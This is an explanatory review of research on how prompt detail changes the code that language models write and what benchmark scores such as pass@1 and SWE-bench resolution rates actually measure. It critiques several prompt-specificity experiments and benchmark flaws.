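# How the detail in a prompt changes the code that language models write, and what their measured ability then means

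## Code models, prompts and how their answers are scored

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Since 2021 such models have been able to write working programs from instructions in ordinary English. The text a person supplies is the prompt. It may be one vague line, a page of requirements or a list of steps for the program to carry out, and the model's code changes with it. Researchers measure coding ability by giving a model many tasks and counting the programs that work, so the model's score also depends on how people worded the tasks.

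Prompt specificity is the degree to which a prompt determines what program to write and how to write it. In *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) describe a highly specific prompt as one that leaves little room for interpretation.

### From prompt to program

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the program is complete. Always picking the most likely token often produces repetitive, poor output (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?*). The software therefore usually picks at random from the more likely tokens. Raising the temperature setting makes the output vary more, while low values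 keep it close to the most likely tokens.

The same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. A sentence in the prompt affects the output only by making some continuations more likely than others. When the prompt leaves a choice open, the model still produces a next token, and its training largely determines which one. A chat assistant can ask the user a question instead, but the usual test format has no user to answer it.

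### How tests turn code into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way to score answers. Each task normally has a reference solution, which is a program known to be correct, and a set of hidden tests, which the scoring software runs on the model's code without showing them to the model. A test for a sorting function, for example, calls the function on a list and compares the result with the expected one. If any result doesn't match, the code fails the task.

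Many different programs do the same job, so comparing the model's code with the reference solution line by line would be simpler but unreliable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that incorrect programs from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, often overlapped more with the text of the reference solution than correct ones did.

The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first answer passes all hidden tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers passes them all. Suppose a model writes five programs for each of two tasks, and two programs pass for task A but none pass for task B. Pass@1 is the average of 2/5 and 0, or 20%. For pass@2, the five programs for task A form ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain only failures, so the chance of at least one success is 7/10. Averaging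 that with the zero for task B gives a pass@2 of 35%.

In general, if c of n programs pass, the estimate for one task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chen and colleagues warn against the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k because it is biased. For task A, it gives 64% instead of 70%.

The choice of k strongly affects the score. On HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues introduced, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure applies only if someone uses the tests to pick out the program that works, and an ordinary user has no such tests.

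A score also depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, because some faulty programs had passed the original tests.

### One task at four levels of detail

Murr and colleagues use a small task that shows well what a prompt can leave out. The program must sort the even numbers in a list and leave the odd ones in place, so [5,3,2,8,1,4] becomes [5,3,2,4,1,8].

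A hurried user might type only "Sort the even numbers in this list." A program that returns [2,4,8] satisfies this prompt. So does one that returns [2,4,8,5,3,1], with the odd numbers moved to the back, or [5,3,8,4,1,2], with the odd numbers in place and the even ones in descending order. The prompt is underspecified, meaning that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it, but only one of those behaviours passes the hidden tests.

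A full description closes most of the gaps: "Write a Python function sort_evens(numbers) that takes a list of integers and returns a new list. Put the even numbers in ascending order, using only the places where even numbers stood before. Leave every odd number where it was." The user can then add examples, such as [5,3,2,8,1,4] → [5,3,2,4,1,8], [4,−2,4] → [−2,4,4] and [] → []. Finally, the user can add pseudocode, the steps of a program written in structured plain language that a computer cannot run:

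```
evens = the even numbers in numbers, in ascending order
result = a copy of numbers
next = 0
for each position i in result, from left to right:
    if result[i] is even:
        put evens[next] at position i
        add 1 to next
return result
```

| Prompt | Choices it takes away from the model | Choices still open |
|---|---|---|
| Brief request | Which numbers to sort | Whether to keep the odd numbers and where; direction of sorting; function name; new list or changes to the old one |
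| Full description | All of the above | How to treat an empty list; any phrase the model could misread; the whole method |
| Description with examples | The empty list; doubts about repeated and negative numbers | The whole method |
| Description, examples and pseudocode | The algorithm, the extra list, the counter, the order of steps | Python wording; which sorting routine to call |

The description and the examples give detail about the goal, which is what the program must do, including its inputs, outputs and edge cases. The pseudocode gives detail about the method, such as the algorithm, data structures and steps to use. Ordinary hidden tests can check only the goal. A program that kept swapping misplaced even numbers until none remained would ignore the pseudocode and still pass. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar task,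 which asks for a function that sorts an array "by using merge sort", but Python's built-in sort would pass all three of the tests provided.

The two kinds of detail are hard to separate in practice. Tracing the pseudocode above by hand gives [5,3,2,4,1,8], so the steps also convey the goal. Adding pseudocode to a vague request therefore adds both kinds of detail, and an experimenter can't tell from a higher score which one helped.

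A longer prompt is not necessarily more specific. Adding a paragraph that urges the model to write clean, professional code makes the brief request much longer but rules out none of the wrong outputs. Even an example can add little. Murr and colleagues' second example for this task is [0,1,2,3,4,5], which should come back unchanged, so a function that just returns its input would satisfy it.

But a couple of words can also define the whole task. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted "distinct positive" from a contest problem about the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers". Once negative numbers are allowed, there is no smallest sum, and only the worked examples in the prompt still indicate the intended problem. A function's name can also reveal part of the goal, as sort_evens does, so Murr and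 colleagues hid the name in one of their prompt styles.

### What the benchmark prompts contain

Five benchmarks recur in research on prompt detail, and their prompts differ a good deal.

HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt contains a function's signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a short comment describing what the function should do, generally with an example or two). Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

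Austin and colleagues created MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 prompts that usually contain a one-sentence description and three tests. Answers are scored on those same three tests, so the tests are not hidden from the model.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records their dates, so researchers can leave out any problem published before a model's training ended. Each prompt contains the full problem statement with sample inputs and outputs, and about 17 unseen tests score the answer (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LiveCodeBench*). The statements spell out permitted ranges and input formats, and often repeat in one place what they imply in another.

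ParEval, from Nichols and colleagues, has 420 prompts for scientific computing. Most are for parallel code, which divides work among many processors. A prompt gives the software libraries to load, a short description, sample inputs and outputs, and a signature. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, split HumanEval and ParEval prompts into preamble, description and signature, and rewrote only the description at many levels of detail. A model's performance curve plots its score against the amount of detail in the prompt.

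*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that users had filed against 12 Python projects. Each prompt consists of an issue, averaging 195 words, and the project's whole codebase, averaging 438,000 lines. The model must edit the code so that tests that failed before now pass and the rest keep passing.

Models now usually attempt repository tasks as coding agents, inside a scaffold, which is the program around a model that lets it run code, use tools and try again. The score is the resolution rate, the share of these tasks in which the agent's code passes the tests. In 2023 the best model, which had no such scaffold, resolved 1.96% of them.

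Most of these benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the benchmark to separate them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, dates this to 2024–2025 for HumanEval and MBPP, when scores reached about 95%. The testing firm Vals AI has stopped running LiveCodeBench on new models; the top score on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard was 90.52% on 1 September 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened by hand, the leading system reached 97.00%, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Kadam keeps SWE-bench Verified and recent versions of the other three benchmarks only for comparison with earlier work, and does not include ParEval in that list.

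If a model already passes nearly every task with the original wording, the benchmark is saturated and extra detail can barely raise the score. An unchanged score is then weak evidence about whether detail helps.

### Tests that check what the prompt never states

Some of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests require details that aren't in the prompt, which is a worse problem than saturation. If the hidden tests for the sorting task called a function named order_evens, a name that isn't in the prompt, every program built to the description above would fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents real cases. One issue concerned how a tool draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so valid solutions crash before any test of their behaviour begins. Another issue described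 one fault in a mathematical function, nthroot_mod, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description left out. The sample was chosen for being hard, so these percentages do not carry over to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up about one in six of that total.

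The 97.00% score looks odd because a system that fails only 15 tasks must pass at least 67 of the 82 that the reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. The most likely explanation is memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. In one case the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the issue did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning reproduced that detail from the software's release notes, which it had seen in training.

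OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The fault is avoidable. Kadam cites DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with checks written by hand for each task. An independent judge disputed the verdict in 1.4% of DeepSWE runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro.

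Austin and colleagues found the same mismatch in 2021. Some MBPP descriptions were ambiguous, such as one that called for the number of squares in a rectangle, and some tests expected operations that nobody would guess. The team corrected part of the set by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79%. The team had edited signatures and tests as well as descriptions, so the gain can't be attributed to better wording alone.

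### What a score measures

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is how much higher the model would have scored with better elicitation. It can be large even when the task text stays fixed. The research group Epoch AI reports in its *SWE-bench Verified* entry that models scored significantly higher after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI also instructs the model in its prompt not to modify the tests, because a model could otherwise fail for sensibly renaming a function.

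A more detailed prompt is also a form of elicitation, but it may supply part of the solution. If a model returns [2,4,8] for the brief request and the right list for the full description, it could evidently already write the program and lacked only the instruction. If it succeeds only with the pseudocode, the person who wrote the pseudocode solved much of the problem. Zi and colleagues raise the same doubt about specialised benchmarks, where a low score may mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the prompt lacks detail.

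## Experiments that add detail to the prompt in steps

Researchers can test whether a model fails a coding task because it lacks ability or because the prompt lacks detail. They keep the task and its hidden tests fixed, write several versions of the prompt with increasing detail, and compare the scores. They began doing this in 2023, and in most of the experiments models passed the tests more often with more detailed prompts. But another language model usually wrote the added detail after being shown a correct program, so the detail could include part of the solution.

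### The first comparisons, in 2023

*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) collected functions from bioinformatics software, which biologists use to analyse data such as DNA sequences. ChatGPT wrote a summary of each function, which served as the prompt. In a side experiment, ChatGPT wrote two summaries per function, one "clear and succinct" and one "highly detailed", and then wrote code from each.

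| Score | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Python, pass@1 | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| Python, pass@20 | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Java, pass@1 | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| Java, pass@20 | 43.8% | 54.0% |

The long summaries improved ChatGPT's Python results a good deal but barely improved its first answers in Java, where the gain of 2.1 points amounts to about one of the set's 50 functions. Over twenty attempts, the long summaries helped ChatGPT solve about five more Java functions at least once, though most of its attempts at them still failed.

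In one pair of prompts, the task is to write a function that merges two lists of breakpoints and drops any value in the second list that is "too close" to a value in the first. The short summary mentions a window size but doesn't define "too close". The long summary defines it as within one window of the other value, limits included. It also names the variables to create, puts a while loop inside a for loop and lists three cases to handle in order. The long prompt resolves an ambiguity in the goal and also specifies the whole method, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 12.6-point gain in Python.

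One long summary, for a function that finds peaks in a signal, was less thorough. It tells the model to follow source code "provided below", but the code isn't there. It also mentions extra conditions for equal values without listing them.

The share of correct Python answers rose by almost half when Tang and colleagues used long prompts instead of short ones. They suggest that small details missing from the short summaries explain the gain. Yet they concluded that ambiguity does not dramatically affect the outcome, because the programs from short and long prompts had a similar structure. The higher scores are evidence against that conclusion. Two functions can look alike and still differ in the one comparison that the tests check.

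Their main experiment kept the summary the same and varied how much of the surrounding code the prompt included. With the summary alone, GPT-4's first answer was right for 13.2% of the Python functions. This fell to 12.7% when the prompt also listed everything the team's software had extracted from the source file, but rose to 38.4% when it included only the code that the function needed, which the team had picked out partly by hand. Choosing the relevant code seems to have mattered more than including more of it. However, the prompts with selected code also told the model to return only a valid, correctly indented function, which may explain some of the improvement. Formatting alone could make an answer fail on this benchmark, as when ChatGPT wrapped its code in explanations that made the program crash.

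Murr and colleagues set out to vary how specific a prompt is. They used GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to generate 26 small Python problems and four prompts for each. Five models answered the prompts. The totals below count individual checks, 63 per model and prompt style, so one faulty function could fail several of them.

| Prompt style | Checks passed, all five models (of 315) | Without text-davinci-002 (of 252) |
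|---|---|---|
| Description only | 222 | 201 |
| Description with example tests | 228 | 212 |
| Example tests with the function's name | 231 | 203 |
| Example tests with the name hidden | 200 | 179 |

The results don't support any ranking of the top three styles, which are within nine checks of each other, or less than three percentage points. Murr and colleagues called tests without a description the most effective style, but that ranking depends on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already outdated. It passed 28 checks with the tests alone and only 16 with the description and tests. Without that model's results, the description with tests comes first.

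Hiding the function's name made the only clear difference. The code passed 31 fewer checks, a drop of about ten percentage points, because without a description the name was the only statement of the goal in words. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on their short summaries, replacing function and parameter names with placeholders but keeping the description. Python pass@1 fell only from 26.0% to 22.8%.

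The four styles also form only a partial order of detail, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. One prompt is more detailed than another if it keeps everything in the other and adds something. Adding tests to a description does this, and so does revealing the function's name. But a description and a set of named tests each contain information that the other lacks, so neither is more detailed.

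### Forty-one prompts for every task

Zi and colleagues named their method PartialOrderEval after this idea. For each task, GPT-4.1 received the original prompt and the reference solution and wrote a step-by-step description, which became the fullest prompt. The barest prompt has no description at all, only the signature and any code that must come before it. Between these two lie 39 prompts, made by cutting the fullest one in three ways:

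- **Summaries.** A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, condensed the text to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words, which gives seven prompts.
- **Paragraph sampling.** Software kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four versions at each level.
- **Sentence masking.** Software removed an unbroken block containing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, starting at four different places.

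Prompts are ranked by detail only within each of these families. A 100-word summary counts as more detailed than a 50-word one, but neither is ranked against a prompt that keeps 60% of the paragraphs. Zi and colleagues then asked whether more detail ever lowers the expected score. That is, if prompt p₁ ranks below p₂ on the measure of detail D, is the expected score on p₁ always less than or equal to that on p₂?

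They tried this on HumanEval and on two sets of 60 tasks from ParEval. One set requires ordinary C++ and the other requires parallel C++ using OpenMP, a standard way to share work among threads, which are streams of instructions that run at the same time. The eight models were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and four of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model gave one answer per prompt, choosing the most likely token at each step.

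Zi and colleagues report the most figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. On HumanEval, its pass@1 was 0.280 with the signature only, 0.799 with a 50-word summary and 0.860 with 100 words. It reached 0.921 at 200 words, then fell to 0.860 with the fullest prompt. On the OpenMP tasks, pass@1 rose more slowly, from 0.483 with the signature only to 0.800 at 200 words and 0.967 with the fullest prompt. With the original OpenMP prompts, it was 0.667.

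The score of 0.483 means the model solved 29 of 60 parallel programming tasks with no description. The function signature must have conveyed much of the goal. In one task, for example, the function is named prefixSum and takes a list of numbers, x, and a second list to fill, output. The performance curve therefore starts from a prompt that already contains a fair amount of information.

Larger models did better at every level of detail, and the gap was widest on the parallel tasks. With 80% of the paragraphs included, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.767 on the OpenMP tasks and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.429. On HumanEval, the same two models scored 0.747 and 0.587. These figures fit Zi and colleagues' inference that stronger models need less detail to reach a given score. The small model often failed even with nearly complete instructions, which shows that turning written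 steps into working parallel code is a separate ability. All eight models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's, which probably need less detail.

### How much of the solution the detail gave away

Zi and colleagues concluded that adding significantly more detail is enough to raise ParEval scores above those on HumanEval. But a person who did not already know the solution could not have supplied most of that detail, so the higher scores don't rule out that the models lack specialised knowledge.

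Zi and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write a hint explaining how to implement the function, step by step and with every detail. They made sure that no prompt contained the full solution word for word, but a solution described in English still reveals the method. The shorter prompts have the same problem because Qwen3-8B condensed them from the same text.

The prefix-sum task shows how early this starts. A prefix sum is a list of running totals. The original description asks for the prefix sum of x and gives one example, [1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2] → [1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26]. The summary written to a limit of 25 words drops the example and consists of these three parts:

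| Words of the summary | What they tell the model |
|---|---|
| "Parallel prefix sum using OpenMP" | The goal and the tool |
| "divides input into chunks, computes local sums, stores partial results" | How to split the work among threads |
| "adjusts with sequential prefix sums, and synchronizes threads for global correctness" | How to join the pieces |

Running totals are hard to compute in parallel because each one depends on the one before. The summary describes the standard solution, which is to split the list into chunks and total each one separately. With two threads, one turns [1, 7, 4] into [1, 8, 12] while the other turns [6, 6, 2] into [6, 12, 14]. The program then adds 12, the total of the first chunk, to every number in the second and gets [18, 24, 26]. A programmer who could write that summary has already solved the hard part of the task. The original description is about as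 long, but its detail is about what the program should compute.

Even ten words can be enough. Another ParEval task asks for the inverse of a Fourier transform, an operation that splits a signal into its frequencies, and supplies a function, fft, for the forward direction. The shortest summary reads "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." Conjugation means flipping the sign of the imaginary part of each complex number. Written as a formula, with N for the number of values, the summary amounts to the whole solution:

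ifft(x) = conj(fft(conj(x))) / N

The 25-word summary of this task lists all four operations in order. The 200-word summary adds little except remarks on how efficient and mathematically sound the approach is, so the word limit is a poor measure of detail. The original prompt doesn't fit on a scale of increasing detail either, because it includes a sample input and output that the fullest prompt leaves out. The fullest prompt scores 0.967 on the OpenMP tasks and the original scores 0.667, but the fullest prompt has a different kind of detail as well as more of it.

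Zi and colleagues also required the most detailed prompts to give Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a pass@1 of at least 0.8, and they edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts to meet that threshold. Their main reported scores come from the same model.

| Benchmark | Tasks solved with the original prompt | Tasks solved with the fullest prompt | Repaired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 tasks) | 142 | 141 | None reported |
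| ParEval, ordinary C++ (60) | 48 | 59 | 6 |
| ParEval, OpenMP (60) | 40 | 58 | 19 |

The OpenMP row doesn't fit their conclusion well. If 19 of the first drafts failed the check, 41 passed, only one more than the model solved with the original prompts, so nearly all of the OpenMP gain would have come with the repairs. For ordinary C++, the drafts alone would have taken the model from 48 tasks to 54, and the repairs from 54 to 59. These estimates are rough because two OpenMP tasks failed in the final run despite the check, so the check and the run can't have been identical, and because a draft below the threshold may still have worked some of the time.

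In the method's defence, a repair may have corrected a mistake in GPT-4.1's description without giving away any more of the solution. The other seven models, which had no part in the check, also did much better with the fullest ParEval prompts than with the originals, so the repairs did not merely suit one model. The experiment shows that these models could write a good deal of parallel code once told which algorithm to use. But choosing the algorithm is a large part of what a specialised benchmark is meant to test, and much of the detail that Zi and colleagues added was the knowledge whose absence they were investigating.

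### Whether too much detail hurts

Murr and colleagues had warned that a very specific prompt might constrain a model too much. The score on HumanEval fell from 0.921 at 200 words to 0.860 with the fullest prompt, which looks like evidence for this. Zi and colleagues suggest that wordy prompts cause redundancy or "cognitive overload".

The ordinary C++ set has 60 tasks, so each one solved adds 0.017 to the score. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rise from 0.867 at 75 words to 0.900 at 150 therefore reflects only two more tasks solved, which is too few to interpret. The dip on HumanEval, where each task counts for only 0.006, is a drop of ten tasks, from 151 solved at 200 words to 141 with the fullest prompt. If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. A proper test would require knowing which tasks the model gained and which it lost.

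Zi and colleagues report a slight decline for the other models too, which makes pure chance less likely. But all the models received the same prompts, so faulty prompts would affect them all. Qwen3-8B wrote the 200-word summaries and GPT-4.1 wrote the fullest prompts, so the two sets differ in wording as well as length. The paper reports no repairs to the HumanEval prompts, so some may describe the task badly. On both ParEval sets, where prompts were repaired, the fullest prompts scored highest. The dip is weak evidence that detail itself does harm, but it is a reason to run a better experiment.

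The results from paragraph sampling need similar care. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 0.747 with 80% of the paragraphs and 0.799 with a 50-word summary. A short text that covers the whole task can apparently beat a longer one that leaves part of it out. But the sampling also scrambled the order of the text, which may explain some of the lost score. In the published example, the inverse Fourier task, the prompt opens with the third step, and the heading for step 4 appears above the explanation of step 1.

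### Which details make the difference

To learn which details to add to a prompt first, Zi and colleagues sorted the contents of their summaries into 20 themes under four headings: what the program must do, its limits and edge cases, how to build it, and how to check it. OpenAI's o3 drafted the scheme and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the summaries of all 284 tasks.

The overall goal appeared in nearly every summary, however short. Input and output formats, core behaviour, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns became much more common as the summaries got longer. Mentions of the choice of algorithm and data structure increased less, perhaps because a list of steps already implies them. In their abstract, Zi and colleagues call input and output formats, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns "key drivers" of the improvement.

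Their method can't show that. It counts which themes appear in longer prompts, and longer prompts also score higher, so any theme that adds length will seem to go with higher scores. Steps were bound to be common because GPT-4.1 was told to write them. To isolate the effect of edge cases, for example, an experimenter would have to add or remove them and change nothing else. The body of the paper makes more careful claims than the abstract and leaves such experiments to future work.

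Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, started from failure instead. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, Python tasks from three benchmarks. Two were versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests. The third was BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks call on 139 software libraries. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the team kept only the tasks that the model failed every time. It then did the following:

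1. The model saw its faulty code and the error messages from the tests and tried again, for up to five rounds.
2. If it found a working program, it received the original prompt, the failed attempts, the errors and the working program, and wrote a new prompt from them.
3. The same model attempted the task ten times with the new prompt. One success was enough for the team to keep it.

In 2,369 cases, a model always failed a task. The retries produced a working program in 986 of these cases, and the rewriting produced a successful prompt in 690, which left about seven in ten without one. Midolo and colleagues compared 627 of the rewritten prompts with the originals by hand and condensed the changes into ten guidelines.

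| Guideline | Share of rewritten prompts | An addition or change of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Give algorithmic details | 57% | The formula that defines the Jacobsthal numbers |
| Specify input and output formats | 44% | The exact labels for the axes of a plot |
| Add examples | 24% | The function called with empty lists |
| State what must hold afterwards | 23% | A minus sign before negative binary numbers |
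| Explain the required libraries | 19% | Which library to use for counting letters |
| Specify errors and exceptions | 12% | The error to raise for a missing product |
| Use assertive language | 9% | "Must" in place of "should" |
| State what must hold beforehand | 7% | A backup folder that the program can write to |
| Name variables consistently | 3% | "Target" instead of "destination" for a parameter called target |
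| Spell out conditions | 1% | Both cases stated, without "otherwise" |

Most of these additions are detail about the goal, but the most common group mixes detail about the goal with detail about the method. It includes the definition of the Jacobsthal numbers, J(0) = 0, J(1) = 1 and J(n) = J(n−1) + 2·J(n−2). This looks like an algorithm but is detail about the goal, because a programmer who doesn't know the definition can't know what to compute. The same group includes GPT-4o mini's instruction to itself to count a number's divisors by looking only as far as the square root, which is purely a method. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that models needed instructions on how to solve the problem.

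The percentages add up to 199%, so the average rewritten prompt contained about two kinds of change, and nobody tested each kind separately. The study also lacks a control group of prompts reworded without any new information. Models can be sensitive to wording, so paraphrasing alone might have turned some failures into successes, particularly since a task needed only one success in ten attempts to count as solved.

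Another problem is that the model had seen the error messages when it rewrote the prompt. Midolo and colleagues discarded rewrites that included code or requirements that only a reader of the tests could know, but this rule is hard to apply. In the plotting task, the original prompt doesn't specify the axis labels, and the rewrite succeeded after adding "Frequency [Hz]" and "Frequency Spectrum Magnitude". No user could have guessed that the tests required those exact words. In such cases the extra detail supplies a requirement that the benchmark checks but its prompt never stated, much as a prompt naming get_annotation would have done for the SWE-bench task.

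Midolo and colleagues then surveyed 50 practitioners from their professional network. Respondents said they often specified formats and the conditions that must hold before and after the program runs, and 88% considered it useful to specify formats. Many also considered examples useful but gave them less often, and only 8% included them in more than three-quarters of their prompts. Seven respondents mentioned context that was not on the list, such as the signatures of other functions in the project. This agrees with the gain that Tang and colleagues saw when they supplied the code a function depended on. The survey records opinions and habits, and the team has not yet run a controlled experiment to measure whether following the guidelines helps.

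The guidelines are still a sensible checklist. When a prompt leaves out a definition, a format or an edge case, the model has to fill the gap, and a user can usually supply these details without solving the problem. The list is ordered by how often models made each kind of change to tasks they had failed, so the order doesn't show which change helps most.

### When the added detail is mostly layout

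In *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025) tested three levels of prompt detail outside ordinary programming. Their 126 tasks, taken from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, concern Ansible, a tool that sets up and maintains servers. The user writes a script, called a playbook, that describes the state each machine should be in, and Ansible makes the necessary changes. Software ran every model-written playbook on simulated machines and checked the result.

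Fourteen small open models each wrote 22,680 playbooks, 15 for every combination of task, prompt level and one of four temperature settings. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had a pass@1 of only 3.5% and a pass@10 of 12.0%, averaged over all settings.

More detailed prompts often raised pass@10 for the more capable models, but at the highest level of detail Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tended to write overcomplicated playbooks. When asked to set up directories on several servers, it added redundant files and checks to a correct solution, and on some other tasks the complications made the playbook fail. Hassan and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed prompts can encourage needless complexity.

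The prompts make that hard to conclude. All three levels contain the full forum post and the same network addresses, four machines, constraint and demand for "comprehensive error handling". Level 1 puts this in one very long sentence, level 2 in several sentences, and level 3 under headings and in lists. The higher levels also tell the model to think step by step. The levels differ mainly in layout, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more information about a task helps or hurts.

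A second experiment in the same study did add information to the prompt, in the form of warnings about common mistakes the team found in 1,411 failed playbooks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 rose from 3.5% to 5.6% and CodeLlama-13B's from 1.0% to 2.7%. Of the nine models with reported results, two didn't change and one got slightly worse. Hassan and colleagues call the improvement marginal in one place and significant in another. Both descriptions are defensible, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate rose by more than half but the model still failed about 94% of the time.

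One of their examples suggests why prompts had so little effect. A playbook is meant to choose a software update according to whether a machine runs version 7 or 8 of the CentOS operating system. Ansible stores the version as text, so the playbook must compare it with '7' in quotation marks, but the faulty playbook compares it with the number 7. Neither condition is ever true, so Ansible skips both steps, and the playbook crashes when it tries to display an update name that it never set. A user could describe the desired result perfectly and still get this error, because the prompt would have to explain how Ansible works to prevent it.

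## Experiments that tell the model how to solve the task

Writing a program takes the ability to find a method and the ability to turn it into working code. If a contestant can't solve a contest problem, but codes a solution in ten minutes after reading the organisers' outline of the method, they had the programming skill but lacked the idea. Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model by giving it the same task with and without the method in the prompt.

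| Without the method | With the method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The model can implement the idea but did not find it |
| Fails | Fails | The model can't implement the idea, or the description is poor; it might or might not have found the idea alone |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model can do both, or remembers the solution |
| Succeeds | Fails | The description got in the way |

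The comparison works only if the added text describes the method and leaves the goal as it was, unlike Zi and colleagues' fullest prompts.

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. If they were right, a model should do well once someone gives it the idea. Later experiments only partly support this.

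### Pseudocode that contains no method

Pseudocode in a prompt doesn't necessarily tell the model how to solve the task. In an early experiment, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, rewrote the instructions for 132 tasks in the style of Python functions. Most of the tasks were unrelated to programming, such as classifying a text, answering a question or rewriting a sentence. The pseudocode for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative returns "positive" if sentiment_is_positive(sentence) is true and "negative" otherwise. It doesn't define sentiment_is_positive, so the model still has to work out how to judge the sentiment. The team deliberately added no steps that the ordinary instruction lacked.

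On the classification tasks, the four small models still gained between 7 and 16 points in F1, a measure of how accurately a model assigns labels, when the instructions were in pseudocode instead of ordinary English. The 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, a model trained on code, went from 0.215 to 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a program that always gave the most common label would have scored 0.362. The score of 0.215 suggests that the model often gave no valid label when the instructions were in ordinary English, which is plausible because nobody had trained these models to follow instructions. The pseudocode spelled out the exact words to return, so much of the gain may have come from a clearer output format, which is detail about the goal.

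### Nineteen steps in a race to train a small model

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave models real methods for tasks built from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model of 124 million parameters as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting unseen web text, falls to 3.28. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants set 21 records, each with a published training script, and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

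Some of those records required an invention, such as Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters during training. Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Other records came from low-level changes that make better use of the chips.

Each task in the benchmark starts from one record's script, and the agent has to match the speed of the next record. The 21 records make 20 such steps, but Zhao and colleagues kept only 19 as tasks. They dropped one because its whole speedup came from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that the script uses. Every task has the same goal, which is to reach the target loss in the shortest time, so the hints can add detail about the method without making the goal any clearer.

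A hint describes what changed between the two scripts, in one of three forms:

- **Pseudocode**, which sets out the main changes in the algorithm and their purpose.
- **Prose**, a description of the changes in ordinary language.
- **A mini-paper**, which presents the changes in the style of a research paper.

The open model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the pseudocode from a line-by-line comparison of the two scripts and a log of the changes. It also drafted the other hints, and the team checked every hint and corrected them where necessary. Agents received no hint, one of the three, pseudocode with prose, or all three.

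The score is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR), which compares the agent's saving with the human one:

FSR = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

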